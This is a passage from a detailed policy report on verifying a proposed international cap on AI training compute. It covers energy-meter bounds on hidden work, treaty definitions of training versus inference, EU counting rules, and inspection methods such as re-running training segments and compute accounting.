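The paper expresses the resulting uncertainty as β. This is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the reading, divided by the most computation the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format. A β of 0.1 means up to a tenth of the machine's full capacity could have gone into undeclared work.

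Hidden work has to satisfy two conditions. Its energy must fit within the uncertainty about the declared work and the overhead, and it must fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The smaller allowance sets the bound:

β = min[h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b, (1 − h) × γ]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term b is the allowance from uncertain overhead, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs than the declared work's.

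For the basic case, Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier has confirmed that the declared work took place and used 16-bit numbers. The declared work then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden work in 8-bit integers uses at least 0.51 picojoules per operation and can run twice as fast. With b = 0.26, the two allowances become 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h). Both equal 1.16 at h = 0.42.

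This worst case exceeds one because the hidden work uses the faster format. It also occurs near the utilisation of an ordinary large training run. At that point the two allowances are equal, so the meter excludes nothing beyond what the machine's capacity already excludes. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, as Kimpson and colleagues think frontier pre-training probably would, the worst case would be 0.66.

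The formula assumes that all the conditions most favourable to cheating occur together, which may never happen, so the researchers also tested real schedules. They ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with only the reported work and one with extra work. The extra work took up between 0.19 and 0.41 of the machine's capacity, and every job containing it passed the energy test. The true worst case for this chip is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16, which makes an energy meter a weak check on its own.

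More information narrows the bound considerably. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
| --- | --- |
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from re-running it on trusted chips at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads measured in the tests | 0.071 |
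| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead can't have been that of a cold one | 0.059 |

The second row requires a trustworthy way to observe the clock speed of the operator's chips, which nobody can deploy today. Without it, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. With a larger mismatch, such as the one Kimpson and colleagues suggest for chips from different vendors, the figure rises to about 0.54. The third row assumes limits on what the cheat does, and a verifier can't confirm those limits from the meter.

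As an illustration only, 0.059 can be applied to the cluster of 100,000 H100s. At its peak rate, the cluster could perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and 5.9% of that is about 1.8 × 10²⁶. Even under the tightest conditions, the meter could not rule out a run at MIRI's cap every two days, or nearly two runs a year at a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, the meter could rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year only at clusters of fewer than about 540 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP only at clusters of fewer than about 54,000.

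Estimates could be less accurate at a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues tested only A100s, one chip at a time, and took their readings from the chip's own energy sensor. A meter on a building's supply would add uncertainty from cooling and power conversion, and they don't yet have a formula for many chips sharing one supply. But they used only total energy, and a verifier might learn more from changes in power over time or from an antenna that picked up the clock speed.

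### A unit for each duty

FLOP is the right unit for the cap, the reporting threshold and any ceiling an operator declares before a run because, unlike chip-hours and energy, it stays roughly constant when a developer changes chips or number formats. The agreement would need an annex as specific as the Commission's, with a narrower margin of error and MIRI's rule on formats. The count should cover the operations a model requires, since developers can calculate these before they start, and should list recalculation separately so that inspectors can reconcile the count with hardware use.

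Compute accounting works better in chip-hours. Operators would report all chip-hours by chip type, including those spent on failed jobs, tests and idle time, and give the utilisation for each stage of each declared run. Inspectors could then compare the total with the number of chips without first agreeing on how many operations each job performed.

Energy readings are most useful where the declared amount of computation is zero. If an operator declares that a group of chips has no power, any reading above zero contradicts the declaration. Chips that are switched on but declared idle are harder to check, because by Kimpson and colleagues' formula an operator could hide work worth about a quarter of an A100's capacity. For busy chips, a registry could use energy to decide which sites to examine more closely, but it would need other records to show that a particular run stayed under the cap.

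## Where inference and fine-tuning end and restricted training begins

An operator has to know which work belongs to a training run before it can report how many FLOP the run used. Chips do much the same arithmetic whether a model is answering a customer, generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning or producing text to train another model. An agreement therefore needs definitions that sort these activities, even if every operator is honest. Whether hardware measurements could expose a false report is a separate question.

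### MIRI's definitions

Article II of the text MIRI published on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradual correction or by any other kind of search or learning. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all qualify, regardless of the purpose of the work or the type of chip.

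Under Article II, pre-training ends when someone first adapts the model to a task or field. Any later run is post-training, as is all training of an AI created before the treaty took effect. Article II doesn't settle whether a partly trained model counts as "created". A developer with a run in progress when the treaty took effect wouldn't know whether the rest of that run fell under the pre-training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

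Prompting, or changing the instructions given to a finished model, falls outside the definition of training because it does not change the model's parameters. Article II mentions prompting only in its definition of "methods used to create frontier models", a phrase that matters for the restrictions on research. That definition excludes prompting but includes generating data.

### Five cases

The table applies these definitions, and the European Commission's counting rules for the largest models, to five kinds of work.

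| Work | What the operator would declare | Counted under MIRI's wording? | Counted under the EU guidelines? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small company's fine-tune | Starting model, tokens trained on, chip-hours | Yes, as post-training, but too small to need a report | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning that mostly generates attempts | Tokens generated, scored and trained on, each separately | Training yes, attempts probably, scoring unclear | Training and attempts yes, scoring presumably |
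| Inference that produces training data for another model | Model used, all tokens generated, model that will learn from them | No, only the later training | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Many small runs on one model | Starting checkpoint of each run and the running total | Yes, but each run separately | Yes, added together if one developer does them |
| An evaluation that changes nothing | Model tested and what happens to its outputs | No | No |

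Small fine-tuning runs are easy to classify. A company that trains an open model of 32 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own documents performs at most 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 13 hours' work for one H100 at 40% utilisation. It could use about 500 times as much text before it had to report the run. Many companies use a technique called LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains only a small set of added ones. This still optimises the model's parameters, but the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token is too high because the chips don't calculate corrections for the frozen parameters. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adjusts its estimates for this.

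Larger adaptations can exceed the post-training limit. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting an openly available model to legal research and other professional work, lists the computation for each stage in the EU's format. The total is 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, including 2.5 × 10²³ for continued pre-training. Under MIRI's agreement, that stage would count as post-training despite its name, because the starting model already existed, and it would be illegal.

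Reinforcement learning is harder to count. If a model trains once on every token it generates, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two of every eight operations as generation. But developers often discard most attempts. If the model makes ten attempts for every one it trains on, generation takes 20 operations for every six of training, or 77% of the total. Another model may also have to read and score the attempts.

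Suppose a 10-billion-parameter model generates 3 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on the best tenth, while a judge model of the same size reads all of them:

| Work included in the count | Total FLOP | Within MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training only | 1.8 × 10²² | Yes |
| Training and generating attempts | 7.8 × 10²² | Yes |
| Training, generating and scoring attempts | 1.38 × 10²³ | No |

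MIRI's definition names reinforcement learning, and a "process" that optimises parameters by trial and error would naturally include the trials. It less clearly includes a separate judge, which isn't itself being trained. An operator could also argue that chips that only generate text aren't optimising anything.

This ambiguity could determine whether a real training run is legal. In the second reinforcement learning stage of *Thomson*, 224 chips generated attempts and trained the model while another 32 ran judge models. The developers estimated utilisation at about 56%, give or take 19 percentage points. At the bottom of that range, the 224 chips would have performed 9.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is within MIRI's limit. Including the judges raises the total to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds it.

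Some companies train on the work their models do for customers. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company uses real users' interactions with its coding tool as reward signals and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day. Counting every customer query as training would overstate the run's compute, but counting none would omit the attempts the model learned from. A reasonable rule would count the compute used to generate any outputs the developer then trains on. The operator of a cluster that generates such outputs couldn't declare it as inference only.

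MIRI's wording works worst for synthetic data. In the earlier example, a large model used 4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate text for training a smaller one. Generating this text doesn't optimise any parameters, so the computation doesn't count and needs no report. If the smaller model had generated its own attempts during reinforcement learning, that computation would probably have counted.

The difference may depend on when the chips generate the text. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), researchers sample from a model repeatedly until it solves a problem, then use parts of the stored solutions in reinforcement learning. They include the sampling in their compute figures, but under MIRI's wording an operator could call it ordinary inference. The Commission's rule avoids this by counting all the samples. Its exception for public data would be a weakness in a treaty, because a state could exclude the computation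 from the count by publishing the text.

A developer could also give a model more computation than the cap by splitting its training into several runs. If Anyone Builds It applies the limits in Article IV to "any training run" and "any post-training run", and no clause adds runs together. A developer could legally pre-train a new model with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP and follow that with ten post-training runs of 9.9 × 10²² FLOP each, for a total of almost twice the cap. The agency would receive reports of these runs and could object, but it would not receive reports of runs below 10²² FLOP. About 26 of those could supply as much computation as Thomson's continued pre-training. An inspector might well treat a series of runs as one process, but Article II has no rule for deciding when a process ends.

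A pure evaluation raises no such problem because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The operator would still declare the chip-hours for compute accounting. Article IV lists safety evaluations among the activities that may receive an exemption. A pure evaluation doesn't need one, but the exemption would matter for testers who fine-tune a model to find out what it could be made to do. If an evaluation's outputs are later used as training data, they belong with the synthetic data.

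### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines also cover when a modified model becomes a new one. This depends on who modifies it.

A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and all later development by the original developer counts as part of the same model. The developer therefore cannot avoid the 10²⁵ threshold by dividing the work into stages. Even if it expects to stay below the threshold, it must track the model's total training compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total reaches that level.

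A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. Its duties then cover only the modification, unless the original model carried systemic risk, in which case the new version is presumed to carry it too. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*, which also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

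The Commission set its threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of extra text takes more computation in a larger model. This treats companies fairly, but it would make a poor cap because the threshold rises with the original model's compute. A third of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13 times MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. The two limits are equal for a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the EU's is higher for models trained with more.

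The one-third test also applies to each company's modification separately. If five companies in turn each added 30% to the training compute of the model they received, the final version would have 3.7 times the original training compute, but none of the five would have crossed the one-third threshold. The Commission's rule for original developers is a much better basis for a treaty, provided it still applies when another company takes over the model.

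### Capability from outside the capped run

Better definitions wouldn't help much if developers got most of their improvements from work that a cap on training runs barely limits. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A finished model can perform better if it uses more computation on each question, and a developer can also use extra inference in a training programme to improve the next model. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the paper, says inference for users could undermine rules based on training thresholds, while the effects of inference during training are more ambiguous. *The Inference Gap*, a conference paper, describes how a developer could stay below a legal training threshold and make up the difference at inference.

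Post-training poses another problem for the cap, because FLOP are a poor guide to its effects. Epoch AI cites training a model to reason step by step as the clearest example. AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that major gains are now coming from using more compute for reinforcement learning.

Few public figures show reinforcement learning's share of training compute. In *Thomson*, reinforcement learning and its judges took 44% of the FLOP and 57% of the chip-hours, though these totals exclude the original model's pre-training. Cursor put 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open model. If the other 15% is the open model's own training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute to improve the model as its makers used to create it, far above the EU's one-third threshold.

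FLOP figures may understate how much of a data centre reinforcement learning occupies. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, against 15% to 35% for pre-training, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. If a model were trained once on every token it generated, generation would account for a quarter of the FLOP. With utilisation of 5% for generation and 35% for training, generation would take 70% of the time.

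Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used published test scores to test the inference argument against MIRI's limits. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla describes the tradeoff as roughly 25 times more inference for a tenth of the training, although these token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Either increase would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but would hardly deter a state that wanted good answers to a few important questions.

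But inference can replace training only up to a point. Scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every inference budget. Two of the models compared, both from OpenAI, fall on either side of MIRI's cap. Training gpt-oss-20b took an estimated 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP and gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on one test of using software tools. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

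So a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would still hold models back, especially on hard problems, though by less than the training figures suggest. Ruiloba Portilla's data is limited, covers mostly science and mathematics, and leaves out sampling many answers and keeping the best.

Using inference to make training data is more worrying. A model could use a lot of compute on each problem, train on its best solutions, and repeat the process from a better starting point. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies were doing this, but the conditions for it exist. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Under MIRI's wording, nobody would count the inference in each round or add up the compute across rounds, and each post-training run could stay below 10²³ FLOP.

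### Four possible replies

MIRI's proposal already includes a separate, lower limit for post-training. This limit would have stopped Thomson's continued pre-training and, on the developers' best estimate, its second reinforcement learning stage. But small runs can have large effects. Before the main work, the developers retrained the starting model to change its values, using 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a twentieth of MIRI's proposed reporting threshold. No practical FLOP limit would catch a run of that size. The post-training limit can therefore slow a long effort to improve an old model, but it can't prevent changes to the model's behaviour.

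Another reply is to lower the thresholds to account for inference. If more inference can replace a factor of ten in training compute, a cap meant to hold models to the level of 10²⁴ FLOP should be nearer 10²³. That would bring more academic work under the cap and make violations harder to find. Negotiators would also need to revise the cap as the amount of training that inference can replace changed, and officials can be slow to do so. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating its 2023 threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

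Scher and colleagues rely more on restricting research. Their list of approved techniques, which MIRI would limit to algorithms that predate the agreement, would block new and more efficient kinds of reinforcement learning, but developers could still do more of the existing kind. Developers could also keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model at inference, such as better prompting, because the definition of restricted methods leaves out techniques that don't change parameters.

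Counting all the training in a model's history would do the most to repair the definitions. It would close the gap for small runs and, if the total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, much of the gap for data generation. A simple total wouldn't work for existing models. DeepSeek-R1 has already used four times MIRI's cap, so any further training, even a small company's fine-tune, would be a violation. The agreement could instead start existing models at zero when it takes effect and allow each one 10²³ FLOP of further training, shared across all its descendants. New models would be allowed 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The total for a merged model would include the training of every model that went into it.

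If all copies of an open model shared one total, thousands of unrelated companies fine-tuning it could use up one another's allowance. Each copy should therefore have its own total, which includes the training done before the company obtained it but not the training others do on their copies. This rule still leaves inference for users unlimited. Some 2026 proposals would partly address that by capping a company's total research computation instead of individual runs.

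### What a declaration of use must contain

Scher and colleagues would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Those two labels are too coarse for a declaration, because reinforcement learning involves both, and a data-generation job looks like inference until someone trains on the output. A commercial purpose such as "legal assistant" is also too coarse, because it could describe running a chatbot or a year of post-training.

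The EU's notification is also too thin for this job. It has to give the total FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated them. A treaty that added up a model's training would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What it determines |
| --- | --- |
| The exact starting checkpoint, its date of creation and the training already in it | Whether the work is pre-training or post-training, and how much of the allowance remains |
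| Whether any parameters will change, including added ones | Whether the work is training at all |
| Tokens generated, scored and trained on, with the size of each model involved | How much computation counts, including discarded attempts and judges |
| The source of any synthetic data and the computation used to make it | How much earlier inference to add |
| The use of the outputs: sent to users, deleted or kept for training | Whether inference may later become part of a run |
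| A ceiling for the work and the model's new running total | Whether the plan stays within the cap |

When the work ends, operators should resubmit the last entry with actual figures and name the resulting checkpoint so that the next declaration can start from it. Runs below the reporting threshold would need a shorter version of the same record, because the running total would otherwise miss them. This requirement would mean more paperwork for small companies than MIRI proposes. For the fine-tune on 100 million tokens, the record would need only the starting checkpoint, the FLOP and the finished checkpoint. The company could keep the record itself until it or a later owner of the model reached 10²² FLOP.

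The use of the outputs is the hardest entry to fill in honestly, because a company may store its customers' conversations with no plan to train on them and change its mind a year later. Operators of inference sites can't declare a decision that nobody has made yet, so the developer that trains on the stored outputs has to declare them, along with the computation that produced them. Inference sites would therefore have to keep token counts for any outputs they save.

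## Records inspectors could check, and re-running part of the work

The entries in a declaration are of little use to a rival state unless inspectors can test them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out four claims, all of which inspectors must establish before they can conclude that nobody broke the rules.

| What inspectors must establish | Violation they would otherwise miss |
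| --- | --- |
| Declared work took place as stated | A false record |
| Declared work follows the rules | An honest record of a run above the cap |
| Declared clusters did no other large-scale work | A run missing from the reports |
| No large undeclared clusters exist | A run at a hidden site |

Even a perfect check of every declared run would leave half of this table empty, because it would not reveal undeclared runs. Suppose the operator of the 1,000-chip cluster reports one run of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, and inspectors confirm every detail. That run took three and a half days. In the remaining 26 and a half days, the cluster could have performed another 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times MIRI's post-training limit, without the inspectors knowing.

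Baker and colleagues judge the whole scheme by its weakest check, because a cheat needs to defeat only one. They add that two small violations of different kinds could together make a large one. One remedy is to set the limit for each check at half the overall limit. Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would then look for 5 × 10²³ FLOP disguised by false records and, separately, for 5 × 10²³ FLOP left out of the records.

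### A training record that inspectors can test

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) estimates that a government that routinely tested declared runs by repeating them in full would need as much computing capacity as all AI developers combined. The paper's method instead repeats small pieces of a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already sketched how such checks could support an international agreement.

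Both designs rely on hashes, which work like fingerprints for files. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so an operator can hand over hashes without revealing any secrets. With a detail from *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, the procedure would go roughly like this:

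1. Before training, the operator sends the verifier hashes of the code, the settings and the training data.
2. The training software combines the data hashes into a seed, a number that determines the model's random initial parameters and the order of the data.
3. During training, the operator saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each segment, which is a fixed number of training steps, and sends the verifier the hashes.
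4. Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks some segments at random.
5. The operator takes the checkpoints, code and data for those segments to a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
6. The trusted cluster confirms that the files match their hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the reported checkpoint.

The hashes stop the operator from rewriting the record afterwards. The seed makes it very hard to start with a finished model and work backwards to a false record, because changing one item of data reshuffles all the others.

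In *SciCheck*, the random choice in step 4 depends on a number that doesn't exist until the operator has committed to its record, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The operator can then delete the segments that the verifier didn't choose. This saves a lot of storage, since one checkpoint of a large model can take terabytes. *SciCheck* commits the hashes after each full pass through the data. Developers often train language models on most of their text only once, so a registry would need more frequent random choices.

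Repeating a segment rarely gives exactly the same parameters. Chips round off their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary from one run to the next. Choi and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the two results are, relative to how much the model changed during the segment:

error = distance between repeated and reported result ÷ average distance of the two results from the starting checkpoint

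The verifier accepts the segment if the error stays within a tolerance based on the error seen in honest repeats. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, re-running segments detected training on 5% more data than declared when the extra data was program code. The researchers also tested adding 50% more data as ordinary text, and re-running detected that too.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less computation and that a verifier can apply to every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage is largest at the first checkpoint after training on that text. If the advantage is missing, the operator probably skipped some of the declared training. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

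This test can't detect extra training, because the verifier doesn't know what undeclared data to look for. Extra training is the greater concern under a cap, so inspectors would still have to re-run segments. Even then, they could miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

### How many segments to re-run

If inspectors choose segments at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is:

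chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the share of segments that are false and k is the number that inspectors re-run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for records of a data centre's network traffic. In its example, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

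The next table applies the formula to a training run with 10,000 segments.

| Share of segments that are false | 30 re-run (0.3%) | 100 re-run (1%) | 300 re-run (3%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

For a run at MIRI's cap, each segment would contain 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 70 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. Re-running 300 segments would take about 21,000 chip-hours.

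The chance of detection depends on the number of segments checked and barely on the size of the site, so sampling is practical even for very large clusters. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster declares a full year of work and uses false records to hide one run at MIRI's cap. Those records cover 0.08% of the year's chip-hours. With segments of 70 chip-hours, inspectors would have to re-run about 3,700 to have a 95% chance of including a false one. That would take about 260,000 chip-hours, or a year on 30 H100s.

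This is a best case, because it assumes that a false segment always fails the test. Loading a very large model might also take more than 30 chips. And the false-alarm rate has to be extremely low, because if one honest segment in a thousand failed, inspectors would have about four false alarms to investigate each year at this site alone.

### Tying the record to the chips

A good training record shows that a run could have happened as described, but not which chips performed it. Shavit proposed linking records to chips by sampling the chips' memory. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and record a hash of that copy. Inspectors would later examine a random selection of chips, and the operator would have to produce a training record that explained each hash.

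Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine for a 90% chance of finding evidence within 30 days of a prohibited run, if each chip saved a copy about every ten days. Scaling his figures to MIRI's cap gives about 7,600 chips a year at a site with 100,000 H100s. He thinks one inspector could examine at least 1,000 a year, so the site would need about eight inspectors. For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, 76 chips a year would be enough. These figures apply to runs of at least twice the cap, because a copy saved before a run crosses the cap isn't evidence of a violation.

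The chips would need tamper-resistant monitoring software, which Kimpson and colleagues say does not yet exist. Shavit also had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and proposed exempting some chips at first.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting is meant to catch work that the operator left out of the records altogether. Baker and colleagues would use the hardware formula to find how many of the cluster's chip-hours the verified work accounts for, dividing the declared FLOP by the product of the chips' peak rate and utilisation.

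Inspectors shouldn't simply use the utilisation the operator reports, because if the chips worked faster than reported, the declared job took less time and the operator had hours left for other work. Baker and colleagues would therefore assume the highest utilisation the job could plausibly achieve. This protects the verifier, but an honest operator with slower software can't account for all its hours.

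The table shows an invented month at the 1,000-chip cluster. The operator is honest, and the inspectors assume that utilisation could have been a quarter higher than it was.

| Declared activity | Hours in the operator's log | Hours the inspectors accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One training run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 420,000 | 336,000 |
| Training repeated after crashes | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Inference for customers | 200,000 | 160,000 |
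| Chips without power | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Total | 720,000 | 590,000 |

The gap is 130,000 chip-hours, or 18% of the month's total. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The inspectors could rule out an undeclared run above MIRI's main cap that month, but not one above its post-training limit. After six such months, they couldn't rule out a run above the main cap either. At a 100,000-chip cluster, a gap of the same percentage would be enough for about 225 runs a year at MIRI's main cap, or two at a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

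Inspectors could narrow the gap by timing the re-run segments on the same type of chip. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could help operators make their software more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since the operators would save money. A government may not want to improve its rival's training software, even for a fee.

Repeated work causes further uncertainty. When a run crashes, the operator returns to the last checkpoint and repeats some of the training. The finished model contains no trace of the lost work, so the operator would have to keep records of it and let inspectors sample those too. Inspectors would also need to look for duplicate entries, or they might accept the same work twice.

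Chips also repeat operations within a run when they recalculate intermediate results, which can raise the number of operations they execute by a third. Inspectors who estimate operations from energy use can't tell whether the extra third was recalculation or undeclared training. They can work out from the code how much recalculation to expect, if they can confirm that the chips ran that code. Baker and colleagues would use a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, to look for operations that serve no purpose. They consider this one of the harder problems.

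### Checking inference

Many clusters spend much of their time on inference, so the accounts also need records of what models produced. Inspectors could re-run the model on a sample of recorded prompts and compare the answers, but these may differ even if the operator's records are honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next token.

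The cause is again rounding. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

Karvonen and colleagues solve this problem by having the operator and verifier use the same seed for the random part of choosing tokens. The verifier gives the model the whole recorded answer and checks which token the model would have chosen at each point. More than 98% of the tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the verifier measures how close the recorded token came to being chosen, since rounding should change the choice only when tokens were nearly tied. This check takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it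 writes new text.

In tests, 300 tokens were enough for the method to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4-bit parameters. The method was less sensitive when the two sides used different chips, because results then varied more even when the declared model was used. With one model, the researchers had trouble detecting a slight change in the setting that controls randomness. A registry could probably tolerate missing such a change, since it hardly affects the amount of computation.

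Another approach is to remove the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text normally, checks it under fixed conditions, and goes back and corrects any mismatch. Operators could turn this on for only the requests that need repeatable answers. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible if operators record their seeds and batches and use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the main rounding problem.

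A matching answer doesn't show when the chips produced it or how many times. Inspectors would need dated hashes to connect it to particular chip-hours.

Inspectors would also need customers' prompts, which may contain medical records or government secrets. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't store this data. Baker and colleagues suggest several compromises: exempting small customers, letting large ones keep their own records, or deleting records within days if inspectors find nothing wrong. The operator could also send the verifier hashes of all its records, then keep only the records that the verifier picks at random. Storage would add only around 0.01% to the cost of inference, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage costs.

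Quick deletion would make it harder to verify the computation behind old outputs that a developer later uses as training data. The operator could keep token counts and hashes without the text, but inspectors would then have to rely on checks made before the text was deleted.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

To re-run a segment of training, somebody has to load the model's parameters, code and data onto chips that the operator doesn't fully control. Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier would keep these secret, which rival governments can't assume.

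In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and protects the chips so that it can trust the results. The operator controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people on the way out to make sure that only the agreed results leave. A training cap suits this arrangement well because inspectors need little more than a FLOP total and a pass or fail for each segment. Enforcing rules against particular training techniques would require a person or a program to examine the code.

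Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. One difficulty is that the verifier would like to use the same type of chip as the operator to reproduce the operator's results, but the operator's government may have influence over the company that makes it. The verifier could instead have the code converted to run on its own chips, or imitate the operator's chips in software, though one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating them would take around 10,000 times as much computing.

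Some of the operators' systems may also be too specialised for a verifier to copy. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments, and the two sides would repeat the process until the segment was small enough for the verifier to re-run.

Secure enclaves could replace the guarded room. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps its data encrypted and hidden from the owner of the machine. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses enclaves for audits in which the developer wants to hide its model and the auditor wants to hide its tests. The chip signs a report listing hashes of all the software in the enclave, and each side checks the report before releasing any data.

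Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, however, because the signature depends on a secret number stored in the chip at the factory. Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave technologies. Enclaves may be secure enough for a company and its auditor, but a hostile government with the chip in its own building is much harder to defend against.

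A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about the private inputs. Anyone can check the proof with little computation, but producing it is slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof for one step of LoRA fine-tuning, on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving the 3,700 segments in the earlier example would take about 260 million chip-hours, or 30% of the 100,000-chip cluster's annual capacity. Proofs could be useful for a few especially sensitive segments, but not for routine checks.

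### Records made to pass the test

The most serious technical doubt is whether an operator could construct data or code that reproduces the reported result without doing the training. Re-running a sample of segments would not expose such a record, because every segment would pass. Researchers broke early versions of these checks, which others had designed to prove who owned a model. Choi and colleagues' methods caught every published attack they considered practical at scale, but they don't claim to have proved that no other attack would work.

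Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors trace a sample of the data to its origin, confirm that the code has the normal structure of a training program, and check whether the model improves at the rate that scaling laws predict. Shavit points out that the verifier can keep some of its tests secret. Operators then have to commit to their records before they know which tests will be used, which may deter cautious operators from cheating.

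Compute accounting also makes forgery harder, because constructing a convincing false record may take a lot of computation, and a cluster with few unexplained hours has little to spare. But the accounts rely on records that inspectors have verified by re-running part of the recorded work. A successful forgery would therefore undermine both checks, which is a good reason to have some evidence from outside the system, such as interviews with staff.

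These checks remain weak for reinforcement learning, because Choi and colleagues' seed depends on having the data before training starts, and here the data includes attempts the model makes during training. Inspectors could perhaps check the attempts as inference and the parameter updates as training, but they would still lack the protection of a data order fixed in advance.

### What researchers have built

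The software for checking training is furthest along. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs. They tried this method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it added little work for the developer. *ReplayAudit* (2026) includes a prototype for checking fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters, although the auditor still sees the checkpoints and data needed for each re-run.

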